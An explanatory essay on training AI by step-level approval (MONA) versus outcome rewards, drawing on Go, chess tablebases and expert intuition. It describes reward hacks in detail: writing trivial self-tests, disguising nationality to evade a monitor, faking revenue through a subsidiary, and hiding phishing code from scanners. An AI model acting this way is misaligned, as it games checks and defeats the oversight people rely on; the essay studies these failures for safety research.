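In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum post made that day, apetresc (2016) described how AlphaGo's reply eventually let Lee's stones break out, after which the program "basically melted down" and wasted its remaining chances. In the same post, apetresc asked whether the wedge would have worked against the best defence.

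AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and its moves again baffled the commentators, according to *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI*, a news report from the day. Anyone who had concluded from the second game that AlphaGo's odd moves deserved the benefit of the doubt would have been misled by the fourth. An evaluator who marks down strange moves loses some good ones but also blocks some bad ones, and a single famous success doesn't show how many there are of each.

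Researchers have since trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. *Champion Model Is No Go*, a summary of the early work, explains that the attacking program trained against increasingly experienced versions of KataGo, moving to the next one whenever it won half its games. It learned to secure one corner and scatter a few easily captured stones elsewhere. It won more than 99 per cent of games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead, which was about as strong as a top-100 European player. It won 54 per cent against a KataGo with modest lookahead, comparable to the world's 20 best players, but the attacking program lost to a person who had never played Go before the project.

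The attacker's reward accurately measured whether it beat KataGo, but beating KataGo was a very poor measure of how well it played Go. A professional judging its moves one at a time would have correctly marked many of them down. Training on those judgments would also have stopped the attacker from learning to beat KataGo, which would have been a limitation if winning were the only goal.

These attacks also show that a superhuman program can be an unreliable evaluator. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, analyses a game against a version of KataGo that had been hardened against an earlier attack. The attacker played poorly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent. A strong human in the same position would also have had a large advantage, but KataGo then fell into a trap that a person would easily have seen. The website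 also reports that a human expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned a different attack from the adversarial programs and beat KataGo with it.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discusses its weakness in positions where a group of stones loops back on itself. Adding examples to the training data has corrected most of these misjudgements, but Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many variations to cover. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes another weakness, a classic Go problem that modern programs all failed, which led Wu to train KataGo on that problem alone. A person and a program judging moves together could therefore catch mistakes that either would miss alone, as long as the person did not defer to the program just because it was the stronger player.

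## Steps justified only by deep search or by intuition

Fan Hui needed about ten seconds to see how move 37 fitted in. An evaluator like him would have marked it down if he had to answer in five seconds, and might well have approved it if he had a minute. The endorsability ceiling therefore depends on how much time and help the evaluator gets before giving a verdict. Endorsement comes in roughly five grades:

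1. The evaluator sees at once that the step is good. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, mention a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find the answer quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it.
2. The evaluator sees it after an explanation. The chess champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters could not see on their own, but weaker players could follow the idea when someone led them through it.
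3. The evaluator confirms it with tools and time. An engineer who doubts that a lighter beam will hold can run a simulation overnight.
4. The evaluator accepts it only because of the proposer's track record. A doctor might start treating a baby because an experienced nurse says it is ill, even though she can't say how she knows.
5. The evaluator never accepts it. An AI with no track record recommends a share and gives no reason. The evaluator turns it down, and the price triples.

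An evaluator who relies on a track record, rather than an explanation or a simulation, is judging the proposer instead of the step. The proposer could then win approval for a step that nobody has examined. Refusing the share wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the evaluator couldn't tell that tip from the many worthless ones.

### A winning move with no explanation

Some chess moves are known to be right although nobody can explain them. They come from endgame tablebases, which are complete solutions for positions with only a few pieces left. To build one, a program lists every arrangement of those pieces and marks the ones in which a player is checkmated. It then works backwards, repeatedly marking the positions from which a player can force one already marked. The finished table gives the result of perfect play from every position and, in many versions, the number of moves to checkmate.

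ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002) describes an ending in which White has a king, a rook and a knight against a king and two knights. The number in the title is how many such positions there are with White to move. In one of them, White can force checkmate in 262 moves by starting with a quiet king move to e6, and every other first move lets Black draw. Stiller's *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (1996) had reported a record win of 243 moves, counted to the decisive capture rather than to checkmate.

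The winning line has no visible plan. According to ChessBase, White sometimes seems to make no progress for dozens of moves, then hems in the black knights, then lets them go for another 30 or 40. On 11 of the first 14 moves, White has only one move that keeps the win. With the black king starting one square to the side, on a1, the win would take 121 moves, and with it on any of three other neighbouring squares, the position would be a draw. Helmut Conrady, the computer-chess journalist who found the position, wrote that only Caissa, the deity of chess, knows why the king must go to e6. According to ChessBase, it is quite likely that nobody will ever understand the moves.

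An unaided evaluator could not reward this king move. Before computers solved the ending, players generally thought it was a draw, so an expert would have had no reason to score this move above any other quiet king move. The aircraft designer's 1,000 emails present the same difficulty. Explaining the move would not help, because no known explanation is much shorter than the analysis itself.

With the tablebase, the evaluator can approve the move in a second. They would know that it wins but not why, which is enough because training needs only a correct score. They can also check any single entry. "Mate in 262" is right if every reply by Black leads to a position that the table lists as a mate for White in 261 moves or fewer, and no other move by White is quicker. Checking every position in the ending this way, at one a second, would take about 565 years, so in practice people rely on a second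 program to do it, much as mathematicians do with computer-checked proofs.

Deep search therefore does not, in principle, limit what step-only training can achieve. In this ending, training with an evaluator who has a tablebase can reach perfect play. The tablebase was computed from the rules alone, so it contains no results from the system in training. But this works only when the rules are exact and there are few enough positions to list. If an AI recommended a merger after an equally long chain of reasoning about competitors, regulators and customers, the evaluator would have no such table to check the recommendation against.

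The value of moves like this is also doubtful. Under the usual rules of chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The winning line, the hardest in the ending to understand, goes past that limit five times, so in a tournament it would probably end in a draw.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Other good steps lack an explanation because the person who proposes them can't give one. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to spot them.

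If much expertise is like this, an evaluator who insists on reasons will reject many good steps, and one who doesn't will need another way to tell skill from guesswork. Kahneman and Klein both worked on this problem. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while Klein had studied experts with impressive intuitions, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. These commanders usually thought of only one course of action, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem.

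Both men accept the economist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. Chess masters are thought to have learned between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. An intuition therefore deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had a good opportunity to learn them, which takes practice and good feedback.

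Fires and sick babies meet the first condition, because a building usually shows signs before it collapses and an infection has early symptoms. Kahneman and Klein think share prices don't, since any reliable public cue would already have changed the price. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet it either. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked such forecasts for years, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

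An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain he could predict how each would perform. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. An evaluator should probably give just as little weight to an AI's stated confidence.

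These conditions limit how much tacit knowledge can strengthen the ceiling objection. A Go program that has played millions of games against itself meets both conditions better than any person could, so its intuitions deserve a lot of trust. An AI that has advised on six mergers meets neither, and an evaluator who ignores its intuitions probably loses little. Unexplained intuition is most valuable where results are plentiful and quick, which is also where outcome supervision works best. Where results are rare, as with the decades-long forecasts that Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped to improve, an AI would have little chance to develop intuition worth trusting.

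The evaluator's judgements are also partly intuitive, and a model can sometimes improve on them. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to diagnose 861 patients. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's diagnoses. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they removed the clinicians' inconsistency. A step verifier trained on one person's ratings might improve on that person's judgement in the same way, though it would also copy any mistake the person made consistently.

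### Approval on the strength of past results

Suppose the aircraft designer sends suppliers 40 queries that it can't explain, and 30 of them lead to a useful change in the design. The evaluator notices and starts scoring such queries at 7.5 out of 10 instead of 5. This still seems to fit the definition of step-only training, since no query was rewarded for its own consequences, but the consequences of the first 40 queries now determine the reward for the 41st.

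An evaluator who scores unexplained steps by how similar ones turned out is providing outcome supervision with a delay. Many ordinary reinforcement learning systems automate this job with a critic, a component that learns from past results to predict how well things will go. The system then learns from those predictions.

Judging steps by their record also brings back the old dangers. An evaluator who did so would learn to approve of the business adviser's accounting tricks, because they raise reported revenue. Kahneman and Klein give a human example from the physician Lewis Thomas. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he was often right. He was infecting them himself, because he checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients. Anyone who judged him only by his record would have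 thought he was an excellent diagnostician.

Some protection remains, because the system can't benefit from the consequences of the step it is taking now, and the evaluator can investigate the 30 successes before trusting the next query. But the more the evaluator relies on the record without investigating it, the closer the method comes to training on results.

People's judgment of a step always depends partly on past results. An engineer rejects a thin bolt because thin bolts have failed before, and people usually decide who counts as an expert by looking at past successes. Relying on these results is harmless because the AI being trained had no part in them. Safety depends on whether the AI can influence the results its evaluator learns from.

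An evaluator could build trust in an AI's unexplained judgements more safely by testing them on outcomes the AI could not have influenced. For example, a hospital could give a diagnostic AI 500 old cases, hide the eventual diagnoses and see how often the AI was right. The AI could not have infected those patients to make its diagnoses correct. If it did well, the evaluator would have a reason to accept similar judgements on new cases without ever rewarding the AI for what happened to a patient in its care. The test would be less reassuring if the AI could recognise old cases and behave differently on them.

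### How evaluators learn to recognise more

People may later learn to judge for themselves a step they at first accepted only on trust. For example, nurses in newborn intensive care units could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but when researchers asked how, the nurses couldn't say. The researchers then went through particular cases with them in detail and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. They confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and turned them into a training course for new staff.

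Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried something similar with a machine. AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind that taught itself superhuman chess by playing against itself. The researchers treated a chess concept as a direction, v, in the space of the network's internal activity. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered, and looked for a simple v, with few non-zero entries, such that

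v · z⁺ₜ is higher than v · z⁻ₜ at each move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in the worse one. A direction that meets this condition represents something more strongly present in the line AlphaZero chose.

Many such directions were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them. They kept only the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because these concepts did not fit AlphaZero's games better than they fitted human games.

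Four top grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no labels or explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
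| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. There was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The study shows that people can pick up some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it provides little evidence of how much, because the researchers chose concepts that a weaker program could learn.

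One puzzle shows how little explanation an evaluator can need. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it further, to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if that pawn had not moved. An evaluator who saw only the bishop's detour might mark it down as a waste of time, but could follow the idea if also shown the next ten moves.

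The puzzles were also a harder test than step-only training would be, because the players had to find AlphaZero's move, while an evaluator only has to recognise it. An evaluator might still fail to recognise it, though. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes cases in which grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

As programs improve, less of what they do may also be explainable in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these ideas with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. This makes an explanation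 in existing human concepts less likely, though the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study learned from examples without such an explanation.

### What Go professionals learned

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all within the first 60 moves of a game. The study used the Go program KataGo to compare each move with the program's own choice. If KataGo's choice gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the professional's gave 52, the move scored 97 out of 100.

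The quality of professionals' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong Go programs the following year. The team also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the collection. Before the new programs, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap. Professionals also left known sequences earlier in the game.

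A point or so is small for a single move, but it adds up over the many moves in a game. The players may simply have memorised the programs' recommendations. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices far more often since 2017, which suggests copying. But Shin and colleagues found that copying can't explain all of the improvement, because the 60 per cent or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position new to the players.

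The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, since everyone gained access to them at about the same time. A natural experiment described in the review *Computers and chess masters* makes a causal link more likely. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players outside the army did. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The attacks on KataGo showed that its evaluations can be wrong, so part of the gain could reflect closer agreement with those evaluations rather than stronger play.

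These studies measured how well professionals play, not how well they rate someone else's moves. But a player who has become better at choosing unfamiliar moves can probably also recognise more good ones, so a professional in 2021 would have been a better evaluator for a Go program than the same professional in 2015. The limit set by human judgment had risen, though probably not to the programs' own level. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185.

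The professionals learned from programs trained on the results of millions of practice games. Developers could do something similar by training one system on results in a simulator and using it to teach the people who evaluate a second system. The second system would act in the real world but never learn from the results of its own actions. Aircraft designers could do this with their simulators of stress and airflow, though those cover only part of the design work.

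## How far a system can surpass the evaluator of its steps

An evaluator can train a system to do better than the evaluator could. How much better depends on the evaluator's forecasts, and simple mathematics can describe this relationship exactly.

Farquhar and colleagues write ordinary training and MONA as two rules for choosing an action. Let s be the system's situation, a an action it could take, and s′ the situation that follows. Leaving out the discount factor, ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the system towards the action with the highest

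r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the total reward the system can expect to collect from s′ onwards. MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + F(s, a)

F is foresight approval, the evaluator's forecast. Unlike V, which can rise because an action keeps leading to good outcomes, F rises only if the evaluator comes to rate the action more highly. In a game like Go, where r is zero until the end, F is the system's only guidance on every move except the last.

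### Two guarantees

Suppose the forecasts are perfect, so that F is always the total reward the best possible player would go on to collect. The trained system will then play perfectly too. On the last step nothing follows, so the system takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is the right choice. On the step before, F is what a perfect player would collect on the last step, and the system will play that step perfectly. So r + F is the true total for each action, and the system again chooses correctly by taking the action with the highest total. The same reasoning works for every earlier step.

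A chess tablebase can supply forecasts like these for endings with few pieces. Farquhar and colleagues call the result an existence proof. A person who could forecast a company's future this well would have little need for an AI's advice on running it.

The other guarantee requires much less of the evaluator. They only have to forecast accurately what would happen if they took over after the action and finished the task themselves. The system will then do at least as well as they would.

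To see why, imagine that the system makes the first move of a game and the evaluator plays the rest. The system picked the move with the best expected result under exactly this arrangement, and the evaluator's own move was one of the options, so the result is at least as good as if the evaluator had played alone. Now let the system make the second move as well. The same argument applies from the new position, so the expected result can't fall. Continue until the system is making every move. If E(s) is the total the evaluator would collect alone from situation s, then on average

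E(s₁) ≤ r₁ + E(s₂) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + E(s₃) ≤ … ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

where H is the number of steps. This is the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. It assumes that training really does find the action with the highest score, and it concerns the reward the task measures, which may differ from what people want.

Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a zero-step improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement. Small improvements at each step can still add up to a large margin over the evaluator. The improvement at each step is the forecast for the system's action minus the forecast for what the evaluator would have done. On average, the sum of these improvements over a run equals the system's margin over the evaluator. In a game of 200 moves, an improvement of 0.1 points a move would give a margin of 20 points, even if the evaluator could have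 understood the reason for every move.

### Four first steps

The theorem doesn't bound how far the system will fall short of the best possible result. Suppose an AI adviser works for an industrial glue company, and a supervisor scores its proposals. The supervisor accurately forecasts what each first step would be worth, in millions of dollars, if the supervisor then took over.

- **A:** Cut prices, which is what the supervisor usually does.
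- **B:** Sell the glue to boatbuilders. The supervisor had never thought of this but sees the sense in it immediately.
- **C:** Buy a small enzyme laboratory. Specialists could use it to make a much better glue, but the supervisor would end up renting it out.
- **D:** Set up a subsidiary abroad. The supervisor sees little use for one. The AI could pretend to sell glue to it and report the sales as revenue, until the auditors found out.

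| First step | Supervisor's forecast | Measured result with the AI's follow-up | True value of that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 12 | −5 |

An AI that imitates the supervisor chooses A and earns 6. An AI trained on approval chooses B and earns 8. An AI trained on outcomes, if it explores enough to find all four results, chooses D, which appears as 12 in the accounts but costs the company 5. If nobody could fake the accounts, it would choose C and earn 10.

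D scores low because the supervisor saw no good reason for it. They didn't have to recognise it as the start of a fraud. C scores low for the same reason, and the supervisor can't tell from the two forecasts which step is the good one.

### Evaluating and generating

B is better than A only because the supervisor can recognise a good step that they wouldn't have proposed. Farquhar and colleagues rely on this when they say that evaluating a plan is easier in practice than generating and carrying it out. Put formally, the claim is that there are steps b for which

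p(b) ≈ 0, but F(b) > F(a) and Q(b) > Q(a)

where a is the step the evaluator would take, p(b) is the probability that they would think of b, F is the forecast and Q is what a step is really worth. If a task has no such steps, approval training has no advantage over imitation. If it has many, the system can go far beyond its evaluator. C fails the middle condition: it is worth more than A, but the forecast for it is lower.

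The AI can also be better placed than the evaluator to judge a step. In Byrnes's example of the laser safety standard, the step is deciding whether the AI needs the document. A commenter on the post about MONA by Farquhar and colleagues argued that the method is worthless for tasks like this, because the evaluator is in effect working alone.

### Raising the forecast for C

Suppose the supervisor talks to a chemist and raises the forecast for C from 3 to 9. C now scores higher than B, so the AI learns to buy the laboratory. But the supervisor also scores what the AI does next. The AI could propose reformulating the glue, which would bring the total to 10, or renting the laboratory out, which would bring it to 3. If the supervisor rates the reformulation at 9, the company gets its 10 million.

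If the chemist explained only why the laboratory was a good buy, the supervisor might forecast 2 for the reformulation and 3 for renting. The AI would then buy the laboratory and rent it out, leaving the company 5 million worse off than if the forecast for C had stayed at 3. The policy improvement theorem doesn't rule this out, because 9 was never an accurate forecast of what the supervisor would have achieved.

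An evaluator has to understand a long strategy well enough to approve each step as it comes up. An explanation that gets the first step approved may do harm if nobody can understand the next step.

### How much a bad forecast can cost

For a single choice, the possible loss has a simple limit. Let Q be the true value of a step when the system follows it up well, and let F be the whole score it receives, including any immediate reward. Then

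Q(best) − Q(chosen) ≤ [Q(best) − F(best)] + [F(chosen) − Q(chosen)]

The left side is the loss. The right side is the amount by which the evaluator underrates the best step plus the amount by which they overrate the chosen one. The right side exceeds the left by F(chosen) − F(best), which can't be negative because training chose the step with the highest score.

In the original example, the supervisor underrates C by 7 and rates B correctly, so the loss is at most 7. The actual loss is only 2, because B is a good alternative. Move 37 probably had good alternatives too.

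The forecasts for all the other steps can be very wrong without affecting the limit. The forecast for D is off by 6, but this does no harm as long as D still ranks last. A supervisor who undervalued every step by 3 would still lead the AI to choose the best one, because only the order matters.

Overrating is more of a problem than it looks, because training selects for high scores. If an evaluator consistently misjudges 1,000 kinds of email, some too generously and some too harshly, the kind they score highest is probably one they overrate. Giving the system more options can therefore increase the loss even if the evaluator's average accuracy stays the same.

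Small errors can also build up over a long task. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, studied a system that acts on an imperfect forecast of the best achievable result. If the forecasts are off by ε, they proved, the total loss in some tasks is at least on the order of

γε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 99. The error can tip the system towards a slightly worse action at one step after another, so a mistake worth one point in any single forecast can cost around a hundred over the whole run.

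Sun and colleagues also showed that looking further ahead helps, as in the longer-horizon version of MONA. If the system optimises the task's own rewards over k steps before relying on the forecast, the loss is at most on the order of γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ). Looking ten steps ahead would reduce the multiplier on ε from 99 to about 9.5.

The formula limits the worst case, and a longer horizon can do worse in a particular task. Farquhar and colleagues built a small example in which a system that considers only the next reward happens to take the right path and scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead goes after a nearer prize and scores −91.

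### The same scores with later rewards added

Without the rule that no later reward flows back, even a weak evaluator's scores can lead to the best result.

Suppose the glue company's supervisor scores each step by its advantage, which is how much it improves on what the supervisor would have done. Price cuts score 0, boatbuilders +2, the laboratory −3 and the subsidiary −5. Once the company owns the laboratory, reformulating the glue raises the expected result from 3 to 10, so it scores +7. Once the company has the subsidiary, the fake sales raise the reported result from 1 to 12, so they score +11.

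Step-only training uses only the first scores, so it favors the boatbuilders. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores over the whole run, so the laboratory totals +4 and beats the boatbuilders, even though the supervisor's opinion of it hasn't changed. The subsidiary totals +6 and beats both. Counting later scores makes up for the supervisor's failure to see the laboratory's value, but it also rewards the fraud.

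Jia and colleagues proved the general result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*: if step scores are the advantages of any policy, however poor, then maximising their sum leads to the same best policy as maximising the outcome. This holds in the example because each total is the final measured result minus the 6 million the supervisor would have earned alone, and subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which is best.

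Raw forecasts of future reward don't have this property. Adding them up counts the same expected success again at every step, so a system can score well by passing through promising positions instead of finishing the task. Jia and colleagues built an example in which the resulting policy fell short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. They warn that language model developers often use such forecasts as step rewards.

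### If the evaluator learns between rounds

So far the supervisor has judged the laboratory by what they themselves would do with it. They could instead judge it by what the AI would do with it, and revise that judgment as the AI improves.

Suppose the AI also practises on cases in which the company already owns the laboratory. The supervisor would never have thought of reformulating the glue, but rates it at 10 when the AI proposes it, so the AI learns to propose it. Before the second round of training, the supervisor sees that the AI can now use a laboratory and raises the forecast for buying one from 3 to 10, so in that round the AI learns to buy it.

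Researchers call this cycle policy iteration. By the policy improvement theorem, each new policy does at least as well as the one before, as long as the new forecasts are accurate. The process stops only when no better policy exists. According to RL Theory's *Policy Iteration*, a set of lecture notes, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks geometrically. If γ is 0.9, 20 rounds reduce the largest possible shortfall to about an eighth of its original size.

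So in principle an evaluator who keeps learning faces no permanent ceiling. But the theorem assumes accurate forecasts of measured reward for every action, including those the AI has only just learned to follow up. If the supervisor bases these forecasts on the company's accounts, the forecast for the subsidiary will climb to 12 along with the laboratory's, and the cycle will end in fraud. If the supervisor learns only by coming to understand why each step works, they can still turn the subsidiary down, but they are not guaranteed to keep improving.

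*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* points out that scientific research has the same difficulty. An evaluator who rewards an AI's experiments for statistically significant results will encourage false discoveries, but one who checks only that the AI registered its plan in advance may be too restrictive to let it discover anything.

Automatically training the evaluator carries a similar risk. In the online discussion of MONA, a commenter suggested having a weak but trusted model act on a stronger model's advice, and rewarding the stronger model for advice the weak one likes. A reply to the post by Farquhar and colleagues warned that if developers also trained the weak model to succeed at the task, it would learn to accept all the advice and would no longer restrain the stronger model. The commenter answered that the stronger model would then have no reason to give good advice, since impressive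 nonsense would earn the same reward.

### How much data outcome training needs

Outcome training can teach a system to buy the laboratory only if final results provide enough evidence that buying it was a good idea. A single result after 50 steps seems to provide little information about any one of them, and researchers had generally assumed that learning this way was much harder than learning from feedback on each step.

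*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* challenges this assumption for learning from a fixed collection of past runs. The task is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals. One receipt reveals almost nothing, but with enough different baskets the individual prices become clear. Jia and colleagues fit step rewards to the totals in this way and prove that the error in judging a policy is at most on the order of

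H^(3/2) × √(C log(N) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded runs, and N is the number of reward functions under consideration. The coverage C is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation to how often the recorded runs do.

C refers to single steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the recorded runs chose at random. Any particular choice appears in half of the runs, so C is 2, but any particular sequence of 20 choices appears in only about one run in a million. Jia and colleagues show that data on single steps are enough to learn from outcomes, because different runs pass through the same situations, and errors in the fitted rewards can't keep cancelling out across all of the runs. Earlier analyses had suggested that data on complete sequences might be needed, which would be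 impractical.

Outcome supervision can still require more data than step-by-step supervision. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated that the number of runs needed for a task of H steps grows with H⁴ when only each run's total reward is available, compared with H³ when every step has its own reward. For a 20-step task, that is roughly 20 times as much data in the worst case.

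Learning only from final outcomes can require an enormous amount of data when one wrong step ruins everything. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens only if all of them are in the right position. Someone told after one attempt which switches were right could open it on the next, but someone told only that it had stayed shut would learn almost nothing. Ren and Xie prove that the data needed for such tasks can double with every extra step. By their formula, getting within an eighth of the best success rate in a 20-step task can take more than 260,000 recorded runs.

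Results are similarly divided for systems that explore for themselves. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under fairly general conditions. It also describes a two-step problem where, as the number of features that determine the reward grows, learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards.

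These findings complicate the case for training on outcomes. A deep strategy that works only if every follow-up step is right resembles the lock, so outcome training may take a very long time to find it. This is less of a problem in Go, where a good move can improve a player's chances even if later moves are imperfect. AlphaGo Zero could also play millions of practice games, whereas a company can't repeat a decision like buying a laboratory that many times.

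The theorems also assume that the step rewards are correct, though an evaluator's forecasts may be wrong. More data will reduce the error of outcome training, as long as the runs include the relevant steps and the measured result is the one people want. But if the supervisor always forecasts 3 for the laboratory, a million more of these forecasts will teach the AI more reliably not to buy it.

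## Good strategies and reward hacks that look equally strange

The glue company's supervisor saw no use for the laboratory or the foreign subsidiary and marked both down, so the company missed out on a better glue but also avoided a fraud. The main reply to the ceiling objection is that when the reward may be wrong, an evaluator can't tell a brilliant strategy they don't understand from a reward hack, so training only on steps the evaluator endorses gives up both.

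The same search can find both good strategies and reward hacks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve found new mathematical results, but it also exploited loopholes in the programs that checked its answers. Some of these checkers tested whether a function was positive by looking only at separate points, so a function that dipped below zero between those points could pass. Mathematicians can repair a check like that and run the search again, but a company can't do the same with a business plan whose flaw will take ten years to show.

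Whether to give up both depends on how common the hacks are and how much harm they do. Suppose nine out of ten strange strategies would each earn a company $1 million, and the tenth would lose it $20 million. Refusing all ten costs $9 million and saves $20 million. Hacks are probably more common than that among the strategies training finds. Outcome training selects for the highest measured score, and a faked result can score higher than any honest one, as at the glue company, where the fraud scored 12 and the laboratory scored 10.

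### A spotlight in the night

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies people understand to the area lit by a spotlight at night. Evaluators can judge what an AI does inside the light but can only guess about what it does outside. Most research on better evaluation is meant to help people understand more strategies, whereas MONA is meant to give the AI no reward for using strategies they don't understand.

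MONA is aimed at reward hacks that need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In a hack that uses a subsidiary to fake sales, setting up the subsidiary achieves nothing by itself, but the fake sales are impossible without it. MONA removes the incentive to take that first step.

The usual alternative is to catch bad behaviour and penalise it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that developers must then notice the problem, find a fix that doesn't ruin the system, and replace the system before it does serious harm. Penalties can also teach an AI to hide its bad behaviour. In the researchers' example, an AI trained to make money starts sending phishing emails, and a program that scans outgoing code catches it. If developers then use ordinary reinforcement learning to penalise code the scanner flags, the AI may learn to disguise the code. Under MONA, disguising the code would earn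 no extra reward, because it wouldn't make the step look more useful to the evaluator. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

### Tests that were too easy

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks, each with a hack they knew about. In the main comparisons, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards and differed only in whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

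In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of Gemini's own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

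Both methods produced better programs after 300 to 400 training steps. By about step 500, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. As a result, it scored higher than the MONA model on its own tests but lower on a separate set of good ones. The MONA model also tried writing easy tests during training, but got no extra reward for them.

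This hack went unnoticed, but it wasn't hard to understand. Anyone who read those ten identical tests would have seen the problem. The separate tests also exposed it. Developers with a reliable check like this can try a strange strategy and see how it does, so they don't have to give up all of them. But training on the check would give the AI an incentive to find its weaknesses too.

### Loan decisions that were too accurate

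The hack in the second task was harder to see. The researchers generated loan applications in which the applicant's cash flow indicated the "correct" decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality indicated it every time. The AI wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. A monitoring model penalised any reference to nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an AI that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

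The MONA model reached roughly that level. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did considerably better, which should have been impossible without using nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. To check, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. This made the second model's decisions much less accurate but had little effect on the MONA model's. The second model had learned to pass on applicants' nationality in a disguised form.

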